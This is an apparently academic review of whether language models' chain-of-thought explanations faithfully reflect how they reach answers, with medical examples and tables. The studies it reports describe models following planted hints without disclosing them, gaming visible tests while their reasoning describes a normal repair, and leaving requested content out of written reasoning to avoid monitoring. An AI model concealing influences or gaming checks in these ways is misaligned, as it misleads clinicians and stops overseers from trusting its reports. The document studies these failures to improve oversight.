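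A complete rationale discloses every critical factor. If the family doctor's letter decided the diagnosis, a rationale that leaves it out is incomplete.

Sound reasoning meets the usual standards of logic or medicine. "APOE4 proves that she has Alzheimer's disease" is unsound even if the model reached its diagnosis that way.

Soundness fits poorly with the other three conditions, because a model can reason badly and still report that reasoning accurately. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this and say that soundness isn't strictly required, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary. For training on expert reasons, keeping soundness separate is more useful, because an expert can judge it by reading the stated reasons, while the other three conditions need experiments.

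| Test | Condition it mainly addresses | What happens | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | Completeness | The experimenter adds a suggested answer to the question | The answer follows the hint, but the rationale doesn't mention it |
| Removed or corrupted step | Causal relevance | The experimenter deletes, negates or rewords part of the rationale | The answer stays the same |
| Counterfactual input | Causal dependence | The experimenter changes a finding in the record | The answer changes, but the rationale gives no reason why it should |
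| Internal activity | Relevance, dependence and completeness | The experimenter copies activity from one run of the model into another | Different internal activity drives the answer and the explanation |
| Close reading | Soundness | A reader checks each step | A step is wrong, but later steps continue as if it were right |

Each test can mislead. A model that mentions a planted hint may still omit other factors that influenced its answer. Deleting a step may leave the answer unchanged even if the model used that step, because the model can reach the same answer another way. For example, it can recall the square root of 144 without the written step "144 = 12 × 12". Conversely, editing a rationale may change the answer only because the edited text is unlike anything the model would write itself, which makes the edited step seem more important than it is.

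Counterfactual tests can overstate how faithful a model's explanations are. One version inserts a random adjective or adverb into the question and, if the answer changes, checks whether the explanation mentions the inserted word. If the answer doesn't change, the explanation counts as faithful by default. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria, 2024) found that this happened in 10% to 70% of cases for models trained to follow instructions.

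Tests of internal activity can find shortcuts that the other tests miss. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model partly used something like a lookup table for "a number near 36 plus a number near 60". When asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. That method is valid and gives the right result, so nobody could have told from the description that it left out the lookup.

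Yeo and colleagues use activation patching. They run the model on a question and save its internal activity. They then replace a few words so that the correct answer changes, and run the model again. They repeat this second run many times, each time restoring one piece of the saved activity. If restoring a piece makes the original answer much more likely, that piece mattered. They do this once for the answer and once for the explanation, then score how similar the two patterns are. A score of 1 means that the pieces mattered in the same proportions for both.

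This method avoids relying on the model's self-reports, but it doesn't check whether the explanation is true. A false explanation that draws on the same words and layers could still score well. The method also needs a separate run for every combination of word position and layer, and Barez and colleagues note that such detailed methods often scale poorly.

Early experiments showed that a model's stated reasons don't always drive its answers. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 example questions whose correct answer was always in the same position. The models often chose that position for new questions, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. Lanham and colleagues (2023) edited models' reasoning and found that the answer sometimes stayed the same. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave hints to two models trained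 to reason at length. When hints influenced their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%.

### Three chatbots and 100 medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) applied several of these tests to medicine in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, giving ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam.

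For the first test, each model answered with up to five reasoning steps, and each step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on. Afolabi and colleagues then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with the word "REDACTED" and asked it again. This changes the question, so it works as a counterfactual input, although they call it removing a reasoning step. The table gives percentages.

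| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original questions | 92 | 86 | 89 |
| Correct after a removal, on average | 90 | 78 | 84 |
| Removals that changed the answer | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| Removals that spoiled a correct answer | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Removals that corrected a wrong answer | 31 | 14 | 22 |

(The text of the study gives Claude's drop in accuracy as one point instead of eight. The rates in the last two rows imply a drop of about eight.)

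About nine in ten removals left the answer unchanged, and Afolabi and colleagues think this is probably because the models made up many of their reasons after answering. But a doctor who reasoned honestly might get a similar result. Suppose a doctor uses all five clues in a question but could recognise the disease from any three. Removing one clue leaves four, so the diagnosis doesn't change.

One of their examples has this problem. A six-month-old boy has silver hair, light skin, repeated infections and unusual white blood cells, which point to a rare inherited disorder called Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The model cites "recurrent bacterial infections" as a reason. After that phrase is removed, the question still says that he has been in hospital several times for bacterial infections. The model has lost almost no information, so there is no reason for its answer to change.

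A more informative test would remove all the cited clues at once, or compare the effect of removing them with the effect of removing clues the model didn't cite. If removing cited clues changed the answer much more often, a reader could learn something about the model from its reasons, even if each one rarely mattered alone. Afolabi and colleagues recommend that future work remove several steps together and use a neutral placeholder instead of "REDACTED". They don't report how often the answers change when a model gets the same question twice, so some of the 10% may be ordinary variation.

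They also say that removals helped more often than they harmed, because the rate of corrected answers is higher than the rate of spoiled ones. But the two rates have very different denominators, since ChatGPT started with 92 correct answers and 8 wrong ones. A 5% loss from the 92 is 4.6 answers, and a 31% gain from the 8 is 2.5, so removals spoiled more answers than they corrected. The same is true of the other two models. Models are also more likely to be unsure of their wrong answers, and such answers change easily.

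This test therefore says little about how faithful the reasons were. The low figure fits both invented reasons and sensible use of overlapping evidence.

### Wrong hints and answer positions

Planted hints gave much clearer results. Afolabi and colleagues added a line such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before the answer.

| Percentage of questions | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
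|---|---|---|---|
| Correct without a hint | 91 | 89 | 87 |
| Correct with a correct hint | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Correct with a wrong hint | 26 | 20 | 13 |
| Followed the wrong hint | 74 | 80 | 85 |
| Mentioned the wrong hint | 0 | 51 | 0 |

The hint clearly caused most of these wrong answers, since the same models got about nine in ten questions right without it. ChatGPT and Gemini justified the wrong answers with medical reasoning that never mentioned the hint, so their explanations fail the completeness condition.

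Claude mentioned the wrong hint about half the time. Mentioning it would help a reader notice the problem, but Claude followed the hint about as often when it mentioned it (80.4%) as when it didn't (79.6%). None of the models mentioned a correct hint, which is less serious because correct hints changed only 9% to 14% of their answers, and in the other cases there was little influence to disclose.

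The size of the effect probably overstates the danger in ordinary use. The prompt flatly states that the hint is the correct answer, rather than attributing it to a patient or colleague who might be mistaken, so a model trained to follow instructions might reasonably rely on it. A program also searched the explanations for phrases such as "based on the hint", so it could have missed acknowledgements worded differently. Afolabi and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found no such errors, but they describe the rates as lower bounds.

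The third test repeated Turpin's experiment with answer positions. The models saw three worked examples in which the correct answer was always B, then answered a new question. When the correct answer wasn't B, they chose B only 1% or 2% of the time, and their accuracy was slightly higher than without the pattern. Gemini was less accurate when B was correct (80%) than when it wasn't (97%), the opposite of what a bias toward B would cause.

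Afolabi and colleagues suggest that newer models may be more robust, or that the questions may have been too easy. No explanation mentioned the positions, but the pattern didn't pull the models towards B, so there was no influence to report. The result is encouraging about this bias, but it doesn't show whether the models' explanations are faithful.

### What physicians and laypeople thought

Afolabi and colleagues also had the three models answer 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a forum where people ask doctors medical questions. Five physicians and ten laypeople rated every answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it.

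| Average rating | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: logical consistency | 4.10 | 4.06 | 4.02 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Laypeople: gives clear steps to take | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Laypeople: easy to understand | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

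The physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT. The laypeople trusted ChatGPT and Claude almost equally (3.98 and 3.91), although the physicians saw a real difference in accuracy between them. Laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians rated those answers more accurate and complete. They tended to trust Gemini's answers more when physicians rated them more accurate.

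The physicians didn't agree closely with each other. The average of five physicians' ratings had a reliability of 0.49, where 1 is perfect, which implies a reliability of only about 0.16 for a single physician. Most were still in specialist training.

The physicians' ratings measure the quality of the answers, although Afolabi and colleagues describe them as measures of faithfulness. The prompt asked for short, plain answers, so there was no reasoning to compare with what the model did. The physicians preferred ChatGPT, one of the two models that never disclosed a wrong hint. They could not have learned this from the answers they read. Three models are too few to show a pattern.

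### Is an omission unfaithful?

Much of the evidence against treating chain of thought as an explanation of a model's answer comes from tests with planted hints. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that researchers read too much into these tests. A model processes many things at once and its explanation has to compress them into a few sentences, so an explanation that leaves out the hint may be incomplete without misrepresenting anything it mentions. Zaman and Srivastava were responding to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues.

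They first reproduced the usual result. They gave three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters general-knowledge and science questions with a planted hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, its explanation did not mention the hint at least 80% of the time.

They then tested the same explanations in other ways. Replacing the whole explanation with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60%, so those explanations did affect the answer. Another test changes the model's weights to make it "unlearn" one reasoning step at a time. For one of the models, unlearning some step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where this test applied.

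Next, they tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They sampled up to 128 explanations per question and estimated the probability that at least one of $k$ would mention it. If the model mentions the hint with probability $p$ each time, this is roughly

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With the professor hint and 16 attempts, it reached nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. It hardly rose with two subtler kinds of hint. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as evidence of incompleteness, and argue that luck would have produced similar growth for every kind of hint.

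The formula doesn't support that last argument. If a model mentions the professor 13% of the time, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is 89%. If it mentions a subtler hint 0.1% of the time, the chance is 1.6%, and the curve looks flat. So a difference in how often the model mentions each hint would be enough to explain the pattern. A doctor also usually sees only one explanation, so the chance of a mention in 16 attempts overstates how often the doctor would see one.

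Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which divides the effect of a hint into two parts. Let $x$ be the question, $x_h$ the question with the hint, $c$ the explanation the model writes without the hint, and $c_h$ the one it writes with the hint. If $P$ is the probability of the hinted answer, then

$$\text{direct effect} = P(x_h, c) - P(x, c), \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P(x, c_h) - P(x, c)$$

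The direct effect is measured by adding the hint while keeping the explanation the model gave without it. The indirect effect is measured by leaving the hint out and using the explanation the model gave with it.

For the retired teacher, the hint could be a letter suggesting Alzheimer's disease. Suppose the model gives Alzheimer's a probability of 10% without the letter. Adding the letter but keeping the original rationale raises the probability to 40%, a direct effect of 30 points. Leaving the letter out but using the rationale the model wrote after reading it raises the probability from 10% to 55%, an indirect effect of 45 points. The new rationale never mentions the letter, but it carries much of the letter's influence by emphasizing the hippocampus and APOE4.

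With the professor hint, Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect for all three models on all three sets of questions. It was sometimes larger than the direct effect and sometimes smaller. They also found indirect effects in several tests with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model. So these explanations had some influence on the models' answers.

One weakness is that the automated judge was unreliable at detecting mentions of the hint in explanations. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the three-dots and unlearning tests on explanations that contained none of the hint's words, and their conclusions held.

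The mediation results at least partly satisfy the condition of causal dependence, but they give a neurologist little reassurance, because the neurologist sees the argument but not the letter that shaped it.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but argue that any notable degree of it is still a dangerous risk. This doesn't answer the objection about measurement, though their distinction between kinds of failure partly does. They call an explanation that omits a shortcut, like Claude's account of its addition, "lossy, not false", and say it can be useful if other evidence supports it. They call a rationale that argues for a planted answer actively misleading, because it describes a decision process that didn't take place.

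Much of the remaining disagreement is about what "faithful" should cover. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all explanations are faithful, and Barez and colleagues don't want to abandon chain of thought. Both groups recommend using several tests together. In clinical use, an omission matters if the missing factor would have changed the reader's mind, so an explanation can leave out how the model multiplied two numbers but should mention a referral letter that affected its answer.

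Barez and colleagues also consider the view that an unfaithful explanation can be useful anyway. A model might copy a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data and explain it with textbook medicine, which would still help a doctor check the diagnosis. They object that the doctor may trust the model too much and that the explanation may hide systematic errors. (How clinicians actually respond to such explanations is a matter for studies of their decisions.)

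### Can explanations become more convincing and more faithful together?

Plausibility and faithfulness don't have to conflict. Yeo and colleagues measured both in explanations from six versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, before and after training to follow instructions. They had GPT-4o rate plausibility and used activation patching to score faithfulness.

The models with more plausible explanations tended to have higher faithfulness scores. Training to follow instructions generally improved these scores. On a test of spotting nonsensical statements, for example, it raised the 27-billion-parameter model's score from 0.39 to 0.51 and the smallest model's from −0.06 to 0.44.

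This is mild evidence against the worry that training on human preferences must make explanations less faithful. But it compares six models from one family, and Yeo and colleagues urge caution because the sample is small. A more capable model may also be better at both tasks. The correlation doesn't mean that a given model's most convincing explanations are its most faithful, which a doctor reading a single rationale would need to know.

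Other results on model size are mixed. Barez and colleagues cite one study in which larger models gave more faithful explanations of commonsense answers and another, Lanham's, in which faithfulness fell as models grew.

### How often papers treat the reasoning as an explanation

Barez and colleagues also examined how researchers use chain of thought, by having GPT-4o classify excerpts from the 1,000 most recent papers that mentioned it in their abstracts, from April 2024 to June 2025. By GPT-4o's classification, 21.7% of the papers had methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning didn't faithfully describe what the model had done. Another 15.2% presented the reasoning as an explanation but didn't base any methods or arguments on it. The share of papers that relied on the reasoning being faithful didn't fall over the period.

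| Field | Papers relying on the reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 14 of 35 | 40% |
| Autonomous robots and vehicles | 14 of 37 | 38% |
| Law and finance | 3 of 13 | 23% |
| All papers | 217 of 1,000 | 21.7% |

The overall figure may be too high. When one of the researchers classified 100 randomly chosen papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels, they disagreed with GPT-4o on 10 papers it had put in the top two categories. If GPT-4o put about 22 of the 100 papers there, as it did overall, nearly half of those labels were wrong. Most of the disputed papers used chain of thought inside a training method, for example by rewarding it, without claiming that it explained the model's behaviour. GPT-4o may also have missed some papers that belonged in the top two categories.

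A developer training a model on expert reasons can reward it for writing like a neurologist because this improves the diagnoses, without taking a view on whether the rationale is faithful. The problem arises when the developer also says that doctors can see why the model reached its diagnosis. Barez and colleagues checked the papers in medicine and the other two high-stakes fields more thoroughly, so the figure of 14 in 35 is probably more reliable than the overall one. With so few papers, though, the true share could plausibly be from about 26% to 56%.

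### Newer models

More recent experiments show that models differ widely in how often they acknowledge hints. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's developer and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

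Young's keyword search also found acknowledgements of the hints in about 87.5% of the models' long private reasoning but in only 28.6% of the answers that users see. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the reasoning is much longer and the answer leaves most of it out. Either way, a doctor who reads only the answer would usually not see the hint mentioned. In the medical study, Afolabi and colleagues examined only the short explanations that the chatbots returned, so ChatGPT and Gemini may have mentioned the hints in reasoning that nobody outside the companies could read.

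The rates also depend on how researchers classify cases. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A difference of a few points between two studies may therefore be due only to their classification methods, but the gap between 40% and 90% is too large to explain this way.

Asking models to be open about hints seems an obvious remedy. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tried it with 11 models in December 2025:

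| Instruction to the model | Trials in which it mentioned the hint |
|---|---|
| Think step by step | 20.7% |
| The same, with a notice that researchers are monitoring the reasoning | 21.8% |
| The same, with an order to look for hints and report them | 100% |

Telling the models to report hints caused serious problems. When there was no hint, they still reported one 68.2% of the time, so a neurologist who received such reports would soon learn to ignore them. The instruction also made the models follow wrong hints more often, by 23.7 percentage points, and lowered their accuracy by 15.9 points.

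When Mehta asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, they said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta concludes that they saw the hints and chose not to report them. But the question was leading, the models could reread the prompt before answering, and their many false reports show that they readily agree a hint exists. The 20.7% also includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so leaving the hint out of its explanation wasn't unfaithful.

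All these tests assume that the model writes out its reasoning and needs to do so. Barez and colleagues discuss an argument that chain of thought should be more faithful on hard problems, because the model has to work out in writing what it can't solve internally. On this view, a model might reach an easy diagnosis without relying on its written rationale, but the rationale for a difficult diagnosis would have to contain the reasoning that produced the answer.

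The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, published evidence in December 2026 that this safeguard is weakening. It measured how hard a mathematics problem could be before a model needed to write down its working to solve it. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

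The institute also told models to leave certain content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The models were following explicit instructions, and 凤凰网科技 notes that the institute gives no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

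Ruling out five alternative diagnoses may well take a strong student less than 40 minutes of thought. If so, a model like GPT-6 Astra could reach a diagnosis before writing its rationale, and the difficulty of the case would no longer be a reason to believe that the diagnosis depended on the rationale. However, findings from mathematics may not carry over to medicine, and a model that can work without writing may still use what it writes.

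## Experiments that train models to give faithful explanations

A test that reveals an influence the model did not mention can also be used to train it. If an experimenter finds that the family doctor's letter determined the model's diagnosis, they can reward the model for saying so. It is less clear what the neurologist's reasons would add, because they describe the patient and not the model.

### What highlights taught older classifiers

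*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trained a classifier in which one part picks the most important words of a text and another predicts the label. One loss rewarded selections that matched human highlights. Others rewarded faithfulness, meaning that the model stays confident when given only the selected words and loses confidence when given only the rest.

They then varied the share of training examples with human highlights from 0.1% to 100%. The selections resembled people's about as closely with half of the highlights as with all of them. Faithfulness showed no clear relation to the amount of human data, and predictions got less accurate as that amount grew.

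Both properties could still improve together if each had its own loss. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, overlap with human highlights rose from 0.25 to 0.79. The confidence lost by seeing only the selected words fell from 0.21 to 0.06, and accuracy stayed at about 90%. But the faithfulness losses don't use the highlights. They compare how well the model predicts from the whole text and from parts of it. (Even that comparison is hard to interpret. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, found that confidence on the highlighted words alone mostly shows how much the surrounding words matter, and doesn't predict whether training on the highlights will help.)

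Specialists' highlights have been disappointing too. In *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to read pathology reports and identify where a cancer began. Adding 96,679 passages highlighted by cancer-data specialists to its training data raised accuracy from 88.5% to 88.8%, while adding the same number of ordinary labelled reports raised it to 90.3%. They measured explainability as overlap with the specialists' highlights, which is a measure of plausibility, so the experiment provides little evidence about faithfulness.

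*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) examined how accuracy relates to both the faithfulness of an explanation and its match to a reference explanation, in models that answer questions about images. When a model's explanation was highly faithful, its answer was right about 90% of the time if the explanation matched the reference closely, and about 12.5% of the time if it matched poorly. When the explanation was unfaithful, the match had almost no relation to accuracy. This is only a correlation, and although the paper calls the references human explanations, a program generated them along with the images in this dataset. Still, the result suggests that a neurologist's approval of a rationale is evidence for the diagnosis only if the rationale is faithful.

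The training method also used the reference explanations, and it raised accuracy on questions with a shifted mix of answers from 36.8% to 43.8%. Using random annotations instead lowered accuracy to 33.3%, so the content of the references mattered. But the model's explanations agreed less with the references after training (the rank correlation fell from 0.29 to 0.23), so the model evidently learned something from the references other than how to produce similar explanations.

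### Making the answer follow the rationale

When a model writes its rationale before its answer, the usual training loss lets it ignore what it has written. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SCOTT*, addressed this by training a small model on rationales that lead to different answers to the same question. For the retired teacher, the model would first learn to write a rationale for mild cognitive impairment and then give that diagnosis. It would later get the same record with a rationale that argues for Alzheimer's disease, and would have to answer "Alzheimer's disease". Copying the diagnosis from the letter can't produce both answers. If $R'$ is the rationale for the wrong diagnosis $D'$, the loss is

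$$L = -\log P(R, D \mid \text{case}) - \log P(D' \mid \text{case}, R')$$

The second term trains the model to follow $R'$ but not to write it.

In these experiments, a 20-billion-parameter model wrote rationales for general-knowledge questions. Wang and colleagues had it favour words that were more probable given the intended answer than given a wrong one. Without this preference, its rationale for why someone with back pain wouldn't enjoy picking strawberries included the remark that the back is not a fruit. With it, the share of rationales that human raters thought supported the answer rose from 48% to 63%. But words that are only probable given the answer also tend to give it away, so the method may increase label leakage.

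To test whether the trained models used their rationales, Wang and colleagues replaced half of the rationales' tokens at random. A model trained on human-written rationales lost as little as 1.1 points of accuracy, so it relied on them little. It was also slightly more accurate than the other models. Models trained on the machine-written rationales were more sensitive to the replacement, and the counterfactual training made them more sensitive still, with little change in accuracy. Larger models were more accurate but less faithful, probably because they could more often answer without the rationale.

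This is direct evidence that good human reasons alone don't make a model rely on its reasoning, at least on easy questions. The remedy has limits, though. A keyword at the start of each training example marks whether the rationale is counterfactual, so in principle the model could follow rationales only when the keyword marks them as counterfactual. The test with random tokens suggests that it also follows them on ordinary questions. Even if a model's diagnosis always follows its rationale, the referral letter can still influence the rationale.

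### Rewarding a model for mentioning what influenced it

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) trained models to mention influences on their answers that their explanations would otherwise leave out. The tests insert words into a question. In one example, Jordan stays late at the office to finish a colleague's report, and the model says that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the text says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late and the model now says that Jordan wants to take credit, the word influenced the answer and a faithful explanation should mention it.

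Let $Y$ be the original answer and $Y'$ the answer after the insertion. Influence $I$ is 1 if $Y' \neq Y$ and 0 otherwise. Mention $M$ is 1 if the new explanation cites the insertion and 0 otherwise. The faithfulness score is the correlation between $I$ and $M$ over a dataset. Half of the insertions in each dataset are influential, so a model that always or never mentions them scores zero.

A fixed set of correct explanations could not replace this procedure, because inserting "secretly" may change one model's answer but not another's. The same explanation can therefore be faithful from the first model and unfaithful from the second. Training can also change which insertions influence a model. For these reasons, Cheah and colleagues built separate datasets for each model, inserting random words in some and opinions such as "My friend says the answer is B" in others.

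They first used supervised fine-tuning to teach two 8-billion-parameter models to predict, with a yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from near zero to above 0.66 in the best case. (The results table lists that figure for a Llama model trained on opinions and tested on random words, and has a similar oddity for the reverse, so the labels of two rows may be swapped.)

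When asked to explain their answers, however, these models still rarely mentioned the insertions, and often wrote that the inserted word didn't affect their decision. The training only rewarded "yes" or "no" in reply to a question that named the insertion, so it didn't change what the models included in their explanations.

Cheah and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward of 1 when $M$ equals $I$ and 0 otherwise. The model gives its answer first, and training applies only to the explanation that follows. The table gives correlations before and after training, for the kind of insertion used in training.

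| Insertion | Model | Same datasets | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Random words | Qwen3-8B | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Opinions | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Opinions | Qwen3-8B | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

If a model mentions half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.66 means that whether it mentions an insertion matches whether the insertion influenced it about 83% of the time. So models can be trained to disclose influences, but this carried over well to new datasets only for Qwen and only for opinions. Cheah and colleagues also report that Llama's training on random words transferred somewhat to opinions (0.178), and take this as a sign that it learned an abstract rule. In their table, however, 0.178 is the figure for transfer from opinions to random words. The figure for transfer from random words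 to opinions is 0.057, about the same as before training.

The published examples make it unclear what "mention" measures. In one, inserting the word "tutorially" changed Llama's answer. The trained model earned the reward by explaining that the person wouldn't worry about giving directions in a "tutorially" fashion. This explanation uses the word but doesn't say that it mattered. In another example, Qwen got no credit for discussing "the idea of smiling" after "smilingly" was inserted. The training may therefore have partly taught the models to repeat the inserted word.

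The influence labels also came from the models as they were before training. If training changed a model's answers, the model was still rewarded for describing its earlier behavior. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) tests whether trained explanations fit the original model or the changed one better, and reports that they can track the change even when the labels stay fixed.

### Changing what the model learns from

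Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach a model to hide a shortcut without anyone rewarding concealment. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, trained a 1-billion-parameter model on arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. The reward depended only on the answer. During training, the model followed wrong guesses more and more often, but its reasoning seldom mentioned them.

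In their terms, information should flow from the prompt $P$ to the reasoning $C$ and from there to the answer $A$. One of their conditions is that the prompt adds almost nothing once the reasoning is known:

$$I(P; A \mid C) \approx 0$$

They tried four ways to discourage the direct route from prompt to answer. All four change only how the model's weights are updated, not the reward or the sampled answers.

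| Intervention | What it changes in the update |
|---|---|
| Update mask | The answer's tokens can't use the prompt directly when the program calculates the loss |
| Gradient mask | They can use the prompt, but the correction doesn't pass back along that route |
| CoT Gradient | Only the reasoning tokens contribute directly to the change in weights |
| FACT | The program disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, and the model learns to cope |

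All four methods made the reasoning mention the guess much more often, and CoT Gradient also made the model considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong. But any reasoning that contained the guessed number counted as a mention. Three quarters of the guesses were right, so reasoning that worked out the answer without using the guess would often contain the number too. A better test changed the number either in the prompt or in the reasoning. With ordinary training, the answer came to depend more on the number in the prompt. With the two masks and CoT Gradient, it depended about equally on both numbers, or more on the one in the reasoning.

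In a second task, models repaired computer programs, and the reward counted only tests they could see. Every version learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs, passing nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. With ordinary training or the gradient mask, the reasoning described a normal repair. With the other three interventions, the list of outputs often appeared in the reasoning too, so a reader could catch the cheating.

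In the third experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems without hints and given wrong hints only in testing. CoT Gradient did not reduce accuracy on normal problems. The model followed wrong hints about as often as with ordinary training, but its reasoning kept showing their influence, while the ordinary model's reasoning did so less and less. Jia and colleagues report that the method adds computation and complexity. The two masks need so much memory that the researchers couldn't use them with a model of this size.

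So the shortcut mostly remains, but it becomes easier to see. Label leakage is a loophole here too, because reasoning that includes the diagnosis meets the information-flow condition regardless of where the diagnosis came from.

### Predicting what the model would do

Another approach rewards explanations that let someone else predict the model's behaviour. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Hase and Potts, 2026), a second model read the first model's reasoning and predicted its answer to a changed question. When the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its reasoning and trained on the better version. This raised the score for detecting the influence of planted cues by 35 points, but accuracy on more varied changes rose by only 2. The gains didn't extend to cues against an answer, which matters in medicine, where a letter may rule out a disease.

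Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected behaviour from ordinary use instead of planting cues in *Would this change your answer?*. One model misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after an automated investigator renamed the function's parameters. Training models to predict the effects of such edits improved their predictions on new kinds of prompts, including those with planted hints. Training on full written explanations worked less well. These explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations' confident, specific claims were often wrong.

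Karvonen and colleagues also found no sign that models have special insight into themselves. When they trained one model on data about a second, it predicted the second model's behaviour as well as the second model did. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found an advantage for self-explanation on different tasks, so the question is open. If there is no advantage, a trained explanation is a prediction based on past experiments, and it could be wrong for a patient unlike any in the training data.

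### A person's reasons and the model's behaviour

Suppose the model gives all four of the neurologist's reasons for the retired teacher's diagnosis, and an experimenter then removes the family doctor's letter. The last column uses the reward of Cheah and colleagues.

| Removing the letter changes the diagnosis | Rationale mentions the letter | Neurologist's reasons given | Faithfulness reward |
|---|---|---|---|
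| Yes | No | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Yes | Yes | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| No | No | 4 of 4 | 1 |
| No | Yes | 4 of 4 | 0 |

The rationales in the first and third rows could be identical, so the neurologist would have to give them the same score. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) therefore argues that faithfulness can't be included in a rubric's scores for completeness or correctness.

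A faithful explanation can also describe bad reasoning. *Self-CTRL* (2026), which scores explanations by how well they predict behaviour, gives the example of a model whose explanation is that it refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". No expert would endorse that policy, but if the explanation is accurate, a user can predict from it exactly when the model will fail.

A developer could reward both targets, but a model that relies on the letter would then receive the full reward for admitting it. To stop the model from relying on the letter, the developer would also have to train the diagnosis, for instance on records where the letter is wrong. Experts could help the experimenter choose which changes to test by saying which facts should change a diagnosis and which shouldn't. Their rationales don't provide this information.

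## Blinded ratings by medical specialists

Doctors are well placed to judge whether a rationale is medically sound, even if it doesn't show how the model reached its answer. In a blinded rating, they score answers without knowing which model or person wrote them. Clinicians compared CLR-voyance with GPT-5 this way, and raters did the same with chatbot answers for Afolabi and colleagues. In a study of infertility care, blinded specialists seemed to prefer the less accurate of two models.

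### Planning fertility treatment

Liu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, used 8,201 patient records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. Each record gives the woman's age, weight, hormone levels, years of infertility, ultrasound report and medical history. The model names the type of infertility and an initial diagnosis. It then chooses a treatment, such as in vitro fertilisation (IVF), along with a protocol for stimulating the ovaries and a starting dose of the stimulating hormone, and gives its reasoning.

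The records contain the doctors' decisions but not their reasons. So two expert physicians wrote detailed reasoning for six cases, and GPT-4o used these as examples to write backward rationales for the rest.

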